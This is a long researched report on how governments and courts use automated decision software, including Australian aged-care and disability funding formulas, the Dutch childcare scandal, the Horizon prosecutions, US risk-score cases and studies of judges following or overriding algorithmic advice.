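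The department said in its defence that it had tested the questions in 22,000 assessments in 2023 and then adjusted the algorithm using more than 200,000 from 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. Another weakness of the 2023 trial is that Taylor Fry, consultants the department hired to check the trial data, mainly judged whether the data were good enough for a system that would work alongside funding decisions. They did not examine whether the tool would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. They also advised running such a system for a period before letting it determine funding.

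Critics have also questioned the results. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. But errors in different tests can also cancel out. Its stronger objection is that no studies have checked how well these combined assessments predict the services people need. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had more than 150 examples of wrong results. Providers have an interest in higher funding, and 150 is a small number beside the total, but a single error rate could easily hide such cases.

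Nobody has yet established how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman's report is evidence of poor safeguards, but the Ombudsman did not test the tool's clinical accuracy.

### Override or escalation?

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill sponsored by the opposition, the Greens and an independent, David Pocock, to bring back the override (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). It would have let qualified assessors overturn a result if they thought the tool had underestimated the person's needs or their urgency. The bill also had to pass the lower house, where the government has a majority, and the law still gave assessors no such power when the Ombudsman reported in October.

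The Ombudsman recommended a slightly different change, which would let the official who makes the final decision replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The government accepted six of the ten recommendations but not this one, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). Instead it pointed to an "escalation pathway" that Parliament had recently approved and should start on 11 January 2027. An assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable for somebody with complex conditions. If a department official agrees, that person can get a different kind of assessment.

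The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, said that escalation and override were "importantly different" but that the government's approach was consistent with the Ombudsman's. With an override, an official could raise Maria's funding simply because the result was wrong for her. Under the escalation pathway, somebody has to show that the tool cannot properly assess her kind of condition, so a fairly ordinary case with a bad result may not qualify.

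Rae also said that humans had always overseen the process, because a person carries out every assessment. But an assessor who supplies the answers and cannot change the result does not oversee the decision. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether assessors would use an override well.

*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reported in late November that a Senate committee had called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. In its interim report, the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The government has promised an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

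### Planned disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) supports about 750,000 people. At present, software helps staff draft a person's plan, and staff can change the draft before approving it. If the person appeals, the Administrative Review Tribunal can change the funding directly.

Under the planned method, an assessor will hold a structured conversation with the person about 12 areas of life, such as mobility and communication. A questionnaire will cover living arrangements and help from family. Some people will also have one or more of 23 more detailed assessments, such as those about equipment or changes to their home. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, explains that rules will then turn this information into a budget across 18 categories of support. The amounts will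 come from quotes, set funding levels or estimates of the hours of help needed.

A member of staff will still approve each plan. In *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, Lyons (2025) described for the Guardian a November 2025 briefing for several hundred staff. A director explained that the computer's budget was "not a recommendation". Staff could accept the assessment behind the budget or ask for a new one, but could not alter the budget. A spokesperson for the agency that runs the scheme said it was "not an automated system", which was misleading because, although a person conducts the interview, the computer sets the amount.

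A manager also told the briefing, citing legal advice, that if the tribunal found an assessment wrong, it could order the agency to do another but could not have anyone else do it. When senators pressed the agency's executives on this point in December, deputy chief executive Matthew Swainson eventually confirmed that participants would no longer be able to appeal to the tribunal against their total funding, according to CathNews. The Guardian's own report, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (Lyons, 2025), added that this would apply in most cases.

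A month later, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) seemed to tell participants the opposite. The fact sheet first assured them that they would keep their review rights and that the tribunal's legal role would not change, and only then explained that the content of a review would change.

The two statements are compatible. The government was describing the route to the tribunal and the tribunal's general role, which stay the same, while Swainson was describing what the tribunal can decide when a case arrives. The tribunal still takes the official's place, but the official will no longer be able to choose the amount, so the tribunal won't be able to either. The table shows the practical difference for three complaints, using the fact sheet's account of the new method.

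| A participant's complaint | Current planning | New planning |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor misunderstood what help I need | The tribunal can reconsider the evidence and change the funding | The tribunal can have all or part of the assessment done again, which may raise or lower the budget |
| The agency applied its budget rules wrongly | The tribunal can correct the plan | The tribunal can check the calculation against the rules |
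| The assessment and the calculation are right, but the budget is too small for me | The tribunal can increase the funding | The tribunal cannot set a higher total |

A participant may therefore still get more money after an appeal, but only through a new assessment or a corrected calculation. The tribunal can no longer remedy the third complaint, although it may be the one people care about most.

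Some senators were surprised that officials could make such a change without new legislation. Anne Ruston of the opposition said it was not up to the agency to decide how the tribunal worked. A health department official replied that Parliament had already passed the necessary law in 2024. A year later, senators had to question officials repeatedly to get a clear description of the change's effect.

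Nobody has yet received a budget under the new method. The government planned to start in mid-2026 but postponed the change after consulting people with disability and their families. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Securing the NDIS for future generations timeline* now gives 1 April 2027 as the starting date. Adults will move first, and all participants should have moved by the end of 2030. In August 2026, the department had not published details of the budget calculations and was still asking when people should be reassessed. The timing could matter a lot because a new assessment will be the main way to get a different budget.

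The final rules may be better than the briefing suggested. Managers had told staff that they would not have to consider independent medical evidence. The August paper says that in most detailed assessments, the assessor will have to check whether the person has relevant medical reports. This requirement does not cover the basic conversation, where a doctor's letter may still have little effect.

### Why would a government choose a formula?

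The best reason for not allowing overrides is consistency. Two people with the same needs can get very different funding if one assessor is generous and the other is strict, or if one family can pay for better reports. The disability agency says the new method will reduce the need for expensive reports, and the aged-care department argues that its algorithm gives people with similar needs the same level of funding. An override would bring back some of these differences, and people who know how to press an assessor would probably benefit most.

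Cost is another reason. Aged-care funding is limited, so extra help for one person may mean a longer wait for someone else. A government can estimate what a formula will cost and change it if the total is too high, but the total cost of thousands of separate judgments is much harder to predict. The disability agency told senators that its modelling showed the new system would save money. Saving money is a legitimate aim, but it gives the agency an interest in the amounts the formula sets.

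Rae also claimed that the aged-care changes had made the system faster. He said the median wait for an assessment was under a month, compared with as long as ten months before, but this compares a typical wait with a very long one. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, puts the average wait in October 2025 at 53.5 days. Waits still seem to have fallen, but it is unclear why removing the override would have shortened them, since a person still carries out each assessment.

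The government also expects the disability formula to reduce disputes. People brought 7,132 new tribunal cases about the scheme in the year to June 2025, 76 per cent more than the year before. The agency's decision changed in 73 per cent of cases. This supports the government's complaint that planning is inconsistent, but it also suggests that many people were going to the tribunal to get what they should already have had. Disputes should fall if a formula produces better budgets, but they would also fall if people learned that the tribunal could not give them what they wanted. The number of appeals alone would not show which had happened.

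A formula can also allow exceptions, as the American disability grid did for claimants it described inaccurately. Australia's aged-care escalation pathway could work similarly if officials agree to use it often enough. This would keep most of the formula's consistency, because the great majority of people would still get its result.

### When the law restored discretion and the software did not

Parliament can also give officials more discretion, and then somebody has to change the software. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, applies to people who receive unemployment payments and have to look for work. If they miss a requirement, such as an appointment, the system can suspend their payment. It could then cancel the payment if they did not get back in touch within four weeks.

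In April 2022, a change in the law required officials to use discretion before cancelling payments, so they could consider, for example, whether the person was in hospital. But software kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. In 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that 964 people had lost their payments this way.

These people had a statutory right that the aged-care assessors' clients lack, but for more than two years it made no difference to them. A caseworker who read the new law could have started applying it the same day, but the program kept applying the old law until the agencies stopped it.

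## What do courts do when an automated system is challenged?

In Australia, the agencies themselves eventually stopped the software that was unlawfully cancelling unemployment payments. When an agency defends its system instead, the people affected may have to persuade a court. Among Dutch, British and American judges, some accepted the agency's rule or the computer's figures for years, while others ended a whole scheme with one ruling.

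### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax office checks later whether they were entitled to it. They had to prove they had paid all their childcare costs for the year, including the share that the benefit did not cover. If they could prove only some of the payments, the tax office set their entitlement at zero and reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

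In 2019 the average family in the scheme had costs of €6,500, of which the benefit covered €4,700. If the family could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own share, it would have had to repay the full €4,700 under the all-or-nothing rule, compared with about €145 under a proportional rule.

The tax office began checking systematically only after 2009, so many parents received repayment demands covering several years at once, sometimes for tens of thousands of euros. The administrative law division of the Raad van State (Council of State), which heard final appeals, accepted the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until October 2019.

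The Raad van State's judicial division later examined its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). In the first cases, parents could prove almost nothing. One family could account for only €1,600 out of €60,000. The statute did not specify what to do when proof was incomplete, and the judges accepted the tax office's strict reading, partly because Parliament had deliberately left out a hardship clause that would have allowed exceptions. The advisory division had warned that such a large scheme needed one.

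From late 2012, the judges applied the same reading to parents who had proved part of their costs. In a much-cited case, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands of euros. The tax office argued that parents would have little reason to pay their own share if the only risk was having to pay it later. Fraud was also in the news, and members of parliament were pressing ministers to be stricter.

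But the district court in Rotterdam was already applying a proportional rule under the same statute. It sent the division a letter, which judges from both levels discussed in February 2014. The division never answered the letter. In 2016 the division limited how far back the tax office could go and stopped it from reclaiming benefits over rounding differences, but kept the main rule.

The division abandoned the rule in two judgments on 23 October 2019. According to *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*, by Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues, the judgments required the tax office to act proportionately both when setting the benefit and when reclaiming it.

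In December 2020, a parliamentary committee condemned the judges as well as the officials, and the government resigned a month later. The division's president, Van Ettekoven (2021), replied that it was decidedly unusual for such a committee to judge the highest administrative court on the law. By November 2021, the division had concluded that it should have changed course earlier, and it apologised to the parents.

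The Dutch division decided about 1,000 cases in which the tax office had set the benefit at zero, so a low review rate does not explain the delay. The division also had the power to change the rule for everyone, whereas the Australian tribunal's Robodebt rulings had little effect because the department ignored them.

### What the risk-scoring software did

From 2013, the tax office also used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of errors. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why they had scored high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the tax office's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

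The model therefore affected who faced a check, and probably exposed more people without Dutch nationality to the all-or-nothing rule. The highest court had accepted that rule before the model existed. Investigators also selected some families without the model. In one of the worst episodes, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and had payments stopped for about 300 of its clients.

The appeals were about whether a parent had proof of payment, and they did not examine the model either. No one could appeal how the tax office had found that parent. If judges had inspected the software and removed nationality from it, the parents it still selected would have owed just as much. The scandal is better evidence of what happens when judges defer to a harsh rule than of what happens when they cannot understand the software.

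### The Horizon prosecutions

In Britain, the courts trusted a faulty computer system. The government-owned Post Office runs most of its branches through self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them. Bugs had created many of these shortfalls. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years.

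Until 2000, Section 69 of a 1984 Act required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer and that it had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Law Commission recommended repealing this rule in 1997, as the Post Office had wanted. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

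A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records that contained the best evidence. Before her trial in 2010, Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data and tried to have the case stopped, without success. A jury found her guilty of stealing about £74,000, and she was pregnant when a judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Many other subpostmasters pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, so no court examined the figures in their cases.

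Each criminal court also saw only one branch's accounts, and a single shortfall can look like theft. Hundreds of shortfalls, in branches whose managers had no criminal record and no sign of extra money, would have suggested another explanation if one court had seen them together.

The pattern became clear when about 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together in 2016. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors and thousands of internal reports. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely. The Post Office had just agreed to pay £57.75 million, but most of it went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case.

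The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions together in April 2021, including Misra's. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024, because separate appeals would have taken years. Compensation has still been slow. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the compensation process as adversarial and blames the Post Office more than its lawyers.

### The presumption about computers in 2026

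The presumption remained in force after the scandal. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about it in January 2025 but had not changed the law a year later, when members of the House of Lords tried to do so through the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Chakrabarti first proposed bringing back Section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

In March she proposed a milder version, under which a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the proposal on 10 March because the minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how, under any new process, people could prove that a computer was wrong without proper access to it. The bill became law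 that spring without the amendment.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the judges and lawyers who write those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). This is a serious objection to Section 69, since prosecutors routinely rely on phone records and similar data. It is much weaker against the March proposal, which required a court to be satisfied only when somebody had a reasonable challenge.

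The committee approved draft rules on a narrower subject, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts are meant to make lawyers follow existing hearsay law when they use computer records, such as those that depend on what somebody typed in. They could help a defendant whose colleague entered the wrong amount, but would probably do less for one whose figures were wrong because of a bug. The next set of changes, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay.

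Other countries ask for more. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German systems must pass formal tests, according to a letter from Levitt that Lord Arbuthnot read from in the March debate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) says that federal rule-makers in the United States have spent three years considering how to test machine-generated evidence, including output that would need to meet the standard for expert testimony if a person gave it. Utah brought in its own rule in March 2026.

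Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an older accounting program that ran in individual branches before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the subpostmaster had died and her elderly husband was still waiting. Fewer than 30 people are in this position, so they cannot show a pattern as large as the one that exposed Horizon.

### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

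Eric Loomis challenged the use of a computer-generated risk score in his sentencing. In 2013 he pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. It rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

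Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He could see the questions, his answers and his scores, but neither he nor the judges could see how much weight each answer carried, because the company treated the weights as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check his answers for mistakes, and that the score was only one of the trial judge's reasons for the sentence. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

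The ruling bars Wisconsin judges from using the score to decide whether to send somebody to prison or for how long, and it requires reports containing the score to carry warnings, including one about the secret weights. But checking the answers is a poor substitute for checking the formula. If the software gave too much weight to a person's age, for example, the score could be misleading even if every answer were correct.

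### Idaho, Arkansas and Houston

Other American courts have been much less tolerant of formulas that nobody could explain. In Idaho, a program set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who were on Medicaid. After the state cut their budgets, some of them sued in January 2012 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, grew to cover about 4,000 people.

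The state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, but the court made it. Experts could then examine how the state had built the formula. Errors and gaps had forced the state to discard about two-thirds of the records it had planned to use. In March 2016, Judge Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, and that the state's notices did not explain the cuts well enough for people to contest them. In a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method.

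Arkansas had a similar dispute over home care, the main example in *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021). In 2016 the state replaced nurses' judgments about disabled people's needs with an algorithm, which reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". State officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and the people who had built and sold it could not or would not explain it either.

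A state judge struck the system down in 2018 because the agency had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. Citron had earlier found the same lack of notice in Colorado. Arkansas later introduced a different assessment tool. Calo and Citron report that New York was still using the algorithm struck down in Arkansas, since a ruling in one state does not bind another.

Legislatures give agencies power, and judges defer to them, largely because agencies are supposed to have expertise. Their broader argument is that an agency that does not understand its own software has a weak claim to either the power or the deference. This is persuasive for Arkansas, but it would not have helped the Dutch parents, because the tax office understood its all-or-nothing rule.

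Houston's school district bought scores from the company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in April 2014. One of their experts got limited access to the software but could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them itself.

The district also said it could not correct one teacher's score alone, because it would have to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's. That made the scores polycentric in Fuller's sense, though the district was using them to make decisions about individual teachers.

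In May 2017, a federal magistrate judge let the teachers take their procedural claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check for errors that could get them fired. He rejected their other claims, including one that the scores were too irrational to use, and never decided whether the scores were accurate. The district had stopped using the SAS scores before the ruling. In a settlement that October, it agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify.

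### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in current and past claims. When an employer's figures did not match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the amount owed, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also sometimes spread earnings evenly over several weeks, as Robodebt did.

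The state later reviewed 22,427 of these fully automated findings and withdrew 20,965, or 93 per cent. These were false accusations of fraud, though some of the people accused had still been overpaid by mistake. The error rate was about 44 per cent in a separate group of cases in which staff had taken part. Staff involvement may have reduced errors, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of claims.

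Claimants and a union sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone that year, and in 2017 it settled and agreed to review old cases. This changed the system, but refunds could not make up for a lost home or a bankruptcy. For that reason, another group, led by Grant Bauserman, had already sued the state for damages in September 2015.

The plaintiffs and the state spent years disputing whether the suit was filed in time and whether the state could be liable at all. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages when the state took their property without the due process that Michigan's constitution guarantees. The complaint was that the agency had taken money without proper notice or a chance to respond, so the judges did not need to study the software code. The state settled for $20 million, and a court approved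 the deal in 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

### When secrecy counted against the government

The Dutch government lost a court case over SyRI, a system that combined records from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The judges were never shown the system. Local authorities had used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. SyRI is often confused with the tax office's childcare model, but the two were separate. Civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued in March 2018, and a trade union joined them.

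The Dutch government would not disclose the risk model or indicators behind SyRI, its fraud-detection system, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020, the district court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life. Without the model, neither the court nor the people whose records SyRI processed could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Nobody received compensation, and agencies remained free to use other fraud-detection systems.

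In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court went further and ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, software that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a non-profit that had found BOSCO rejecting people who qualified, had asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, citing copyright and security, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reasoned that the public has a strong interest in checking software that decides who gets a social benefit. The ruling lets outsiders look for errors that affect many households at once, though it did not correct any household's bill.

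### Why did some challenges succeed?

The table gives two possible explanations: how much of the system the court could see, and whether the claim challenged one result or the whole system.

| Challenge | Time to the main ruling | What the court could see | What the claim attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare appeals | 8 years from the first rulings to the reversal | The whole rule | One family's debt | Parents lost until 2019 |
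| Horizon prosecutions | Often a year or two each | One branch's figures and few error records | One shortfall | Convictions |
| Subpostmasters' joint claim | Over 3 years | Error logs and internal reports | Horizon itself | The court found serious faults |
| *Loomis* | 3 years | The answers and scores, but not the weights | One sentence | The sentence stood |
| *K.W.* | 4 years | The formula and its data | The budget tool | The court found it unlawful |
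| Houston | 3 years | Very little of the software | The scoring of teachers | One claim survived, then a settlement |
| Bauserman (MiDAS) | Nearly 7 years | The agency's procedure | The treatment of everyone wrongly accused | Damages became possible |
| SyRI | 2 years | The legislation, but not the model | The legislation | The system ended |
| BOSCO | 7 years from the request | A description, but not the code | The secrecy of the code | The government had to disclose it |

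The target of the claim fits the results better. Every successful challenge in the table except the Dutch appeals of 2019 attacked something that affected many people. A group can show a pattern that one person cannot, and its members can share the cost of experts. But a single claimant can change a whole system, as Amato did in Australia, if the government concedes the point or the court has the authority to set a general rule. Loomis lost even though his argument applied to every defendant with a COMPAS score.

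These cases are a poor sample for measuring how much the target of a challenge matters. Civil rights groups choose the claims they expect to win, and a system-wide claim that a judge throws out early rarely becomes well known. Some of the difference may therefore come from better lawyers and stronger facts.

Access to the error logs made a large difference to the subpostmasters. Horizon looked reliable in hundreds of criminal cases and unreliable once a judge had seen the logs, although the joint claim also had more money behind it and a trial specifically about the software. But access cannot explain the Dutch cases. Judges there upheld the childcare rule for eight years even though they could read all of it, and the court in The Hague ruled against SyRI without ever seeing its model.

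In both cases, secrecy hurt the side that had the burden of proof. The law presumed that Horizon worked, so Misra had to show that it did not, and the missing error records counted against her. In The Hague, the missing risk model counted against the government, which had to justify intruding on people's private lives.

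## Do judges and officials keep control when software advises them?

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS risk score. Nobody can check that for one defendant, but researchers can compare thousands of decisions made with and without a score to see how often the advice changed the result and whether the results got better. Officials who often overrule software do not necessarily make better decisions, because they can still miss most of its mistakes.

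### Risk scores in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who had no record of violence. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to make room for violent offenders serving longer sentences. A prosecutor or probation officer added up points for factors such as age, employment and earlier convictions. If the total was below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front sheet recommended an alternative such as probation, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

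Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared very similar defendants just below and just above the risk-score cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who narrowly got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

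The overall rate of imprisonment for these offences did not change, but judges were harsher with high scorers and more lenient with low scorers. If the score had helped them predict who would reoffend, crime should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher risk scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scheme raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge may reasonably think a 19-year-old is less to blame, but a study that counted only reoffending would treat this leniency as a mistake. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac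 (2024) calculated that if judges had always followed the tool, imprisonment would have fallen overall but young people's sentences would have been longer.

Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because judges there used their discretion to treat high-scoring white defendants more leniently than black defendants with the same scores.

A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range, yet sentences for rape fell after it was introduced. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that it is worse for a judge to release someone who reoffends than to lock up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have given them political cover for a lenient sentence, in which case the software changed decisions without giving judges new information about the defendant.

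### A randomised trial in Dane County

At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history, recommends one or the other. In a trial, researchers chose at random which cases came with this recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from the trial, about 40 per cent of the total. The table shows how often the judge required cash.

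| The tool's recommendation | Judge had not seen it | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Release on a signature | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

Judges agreed with the tool in about 70 per cent of cases when they had not seen its advice and 75.5 per cent when they had. As in Virginia, the advice had more effect on who got the harsher decision than on how many people got it.

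It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows how a person who had to post cash would have behaved if released on a signature. Random assignment partly solves this. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If fewer of them turn up among the people released in one group, the rest must be among those who had to post cash. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference between the two error rates without knowing either rate:

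change in error rate = change in share released who then misbehaved − change in share released who behaved

There was no significant difference in missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have complied without it. Judges therefore had good reason to ignore much of its advice, but seeing the advice did not make them noticeably better at spotting wrong recommendations.

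Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from Meta. It too would have required cash unnecessarily more often than the judges did. Current models are much stronger and might do better, but a model given only a dozen facts about a person would still lack some of what a judge learns at the hearing.

These are interim results, but they match the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges are unusually independent, however, and a benefits caseworker with a supervisor and a daily target may be more likely to follow the software's advice.

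### Blind and selective reliance

People show automation bias when they follow software despite good evidence that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants received predictions of how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted the predictions. Some learned that an algorithm had made the predictions, and others that a human expert had.

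Participants in both experiments, 605 in the first and 904 in the second, were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from software or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A human check could therefore make a biased system worse if officials correct its mistakes about some groups but not others.

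The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither problem. It took place shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The experiments also tested whether people trust software more than experts, but they don't rule out that people trust both too much.

Evidence from a real office is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to each child and a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the software could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they could compare each score with the caller's account and the family's records.

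Lawyers at a Dutch court also changed their decisions when software assisted them. Kolkman, Bex and colleagues helped the court develop an AI system for traffic-fine appeals that reach a judge under the Mulder Act, and they report the results in *Justitia ex machina* (2024). They interviewed and observed staff and ran an experiment comparing decisions made with and without the system. They concluded that AI works best as support for legal decisions and that the way the court handles these appeals may reduce some of the risks.

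The researchers helped build the system, so this was not an independent evaluation. A changed decision is also hard to interpret on its own. A lawyer who changes her mind may have noticed an argument she had missed, or she may have assumed the computer was more likely to be right.

Software can also affect an appeal before anyone reads it. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, Dutch courts have considered using AI to bundle similar traffic-fine cases. This would save time, but a driver with an unusual defence could be bundled with people who said only that they had not seen the sign.

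### Green and Elish on human oversight

Many governments require a person to check what software proposes. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some prohibit decisions made by software alone, some require that an official be free to overrule the software, and others require "meaningful" oversight, for example by trained people who can understand how the software works.

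Green argues that the great majority of research shows people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Judges in Virginia and Dane County rejected a lot of advice, but frequent disagreement does not show that they caught its errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and officials reverse a quarter at random. They would correct about 10 mistakes and create about 240 new ones. Oversight helps only if officials are much more likely to reverse wrong recommendations than right ones. Allegheny's hotline staff did this to some extent, so Green's pessimism does not hold everywhere.

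His second argument, a political one, is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt software it could not otherwise defend. When critics point out the software's mistakes, the agency can reply that an official will catch them. If the official does not, the supplier and the politicians who approved the software can blame the official. Oversight can therefore make a flawed system look legitimate without making it safer. This argument still has some force where oversight works moderately well, because the agency may be promising much more than its staff can deliver.

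The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a complicated automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Britain's subpostmasters were also blamed for shortfalls that Horizon had created, although nobody had asked them to supervise the software.

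A caseworker can be blamed for approving a wrong refusal, since her name is on the letter. But if she overrules the software and turns out to be wrong, she cannot defend herself by saying that she followed the system. Approving the recommendation is therefore often safer for her, even if she disagrees with it.

### China's smart courts

Chinese courts have used similar software to manage their own judges. The Supreme People's Court began promoting "smart courts" in the mid-2010s. Much of the programme is ordinary computing, such as online filing and video hearings, but some systems suggest outcomes. These systems take facts from the file, such as the value of stolen goods, find earlier judgments with similar facts and show the usual range of sentences. If the judge drafts a sentence outside that range, the system can display a warning, and in some courts it also alerts a senior colleague.

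In 2022, the head of the information centre at China's Supreme People's Court wrote that judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its advice. In December of that year, the court issued rules saying that AI output was only for reference and that judges remained responsible for their decisions. Courts have since begun using language models. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system in Shenzhen that covers 85 steps of court procedure in almost all civil and commercial cases. It lists concerns that judges may rely on the system too much and that responsibility for its errors is unclear.

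Official announcements don't reliably show how judges use these systems. Rachel Stern and three colleagues, who studied the programme in 2021, found that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. Judges have often told Chinese scholars that the tools for finding similar cases return poor matches and that many judges don't use them. Stern and her colleagues still warned that the technology could weaken judges' authority.

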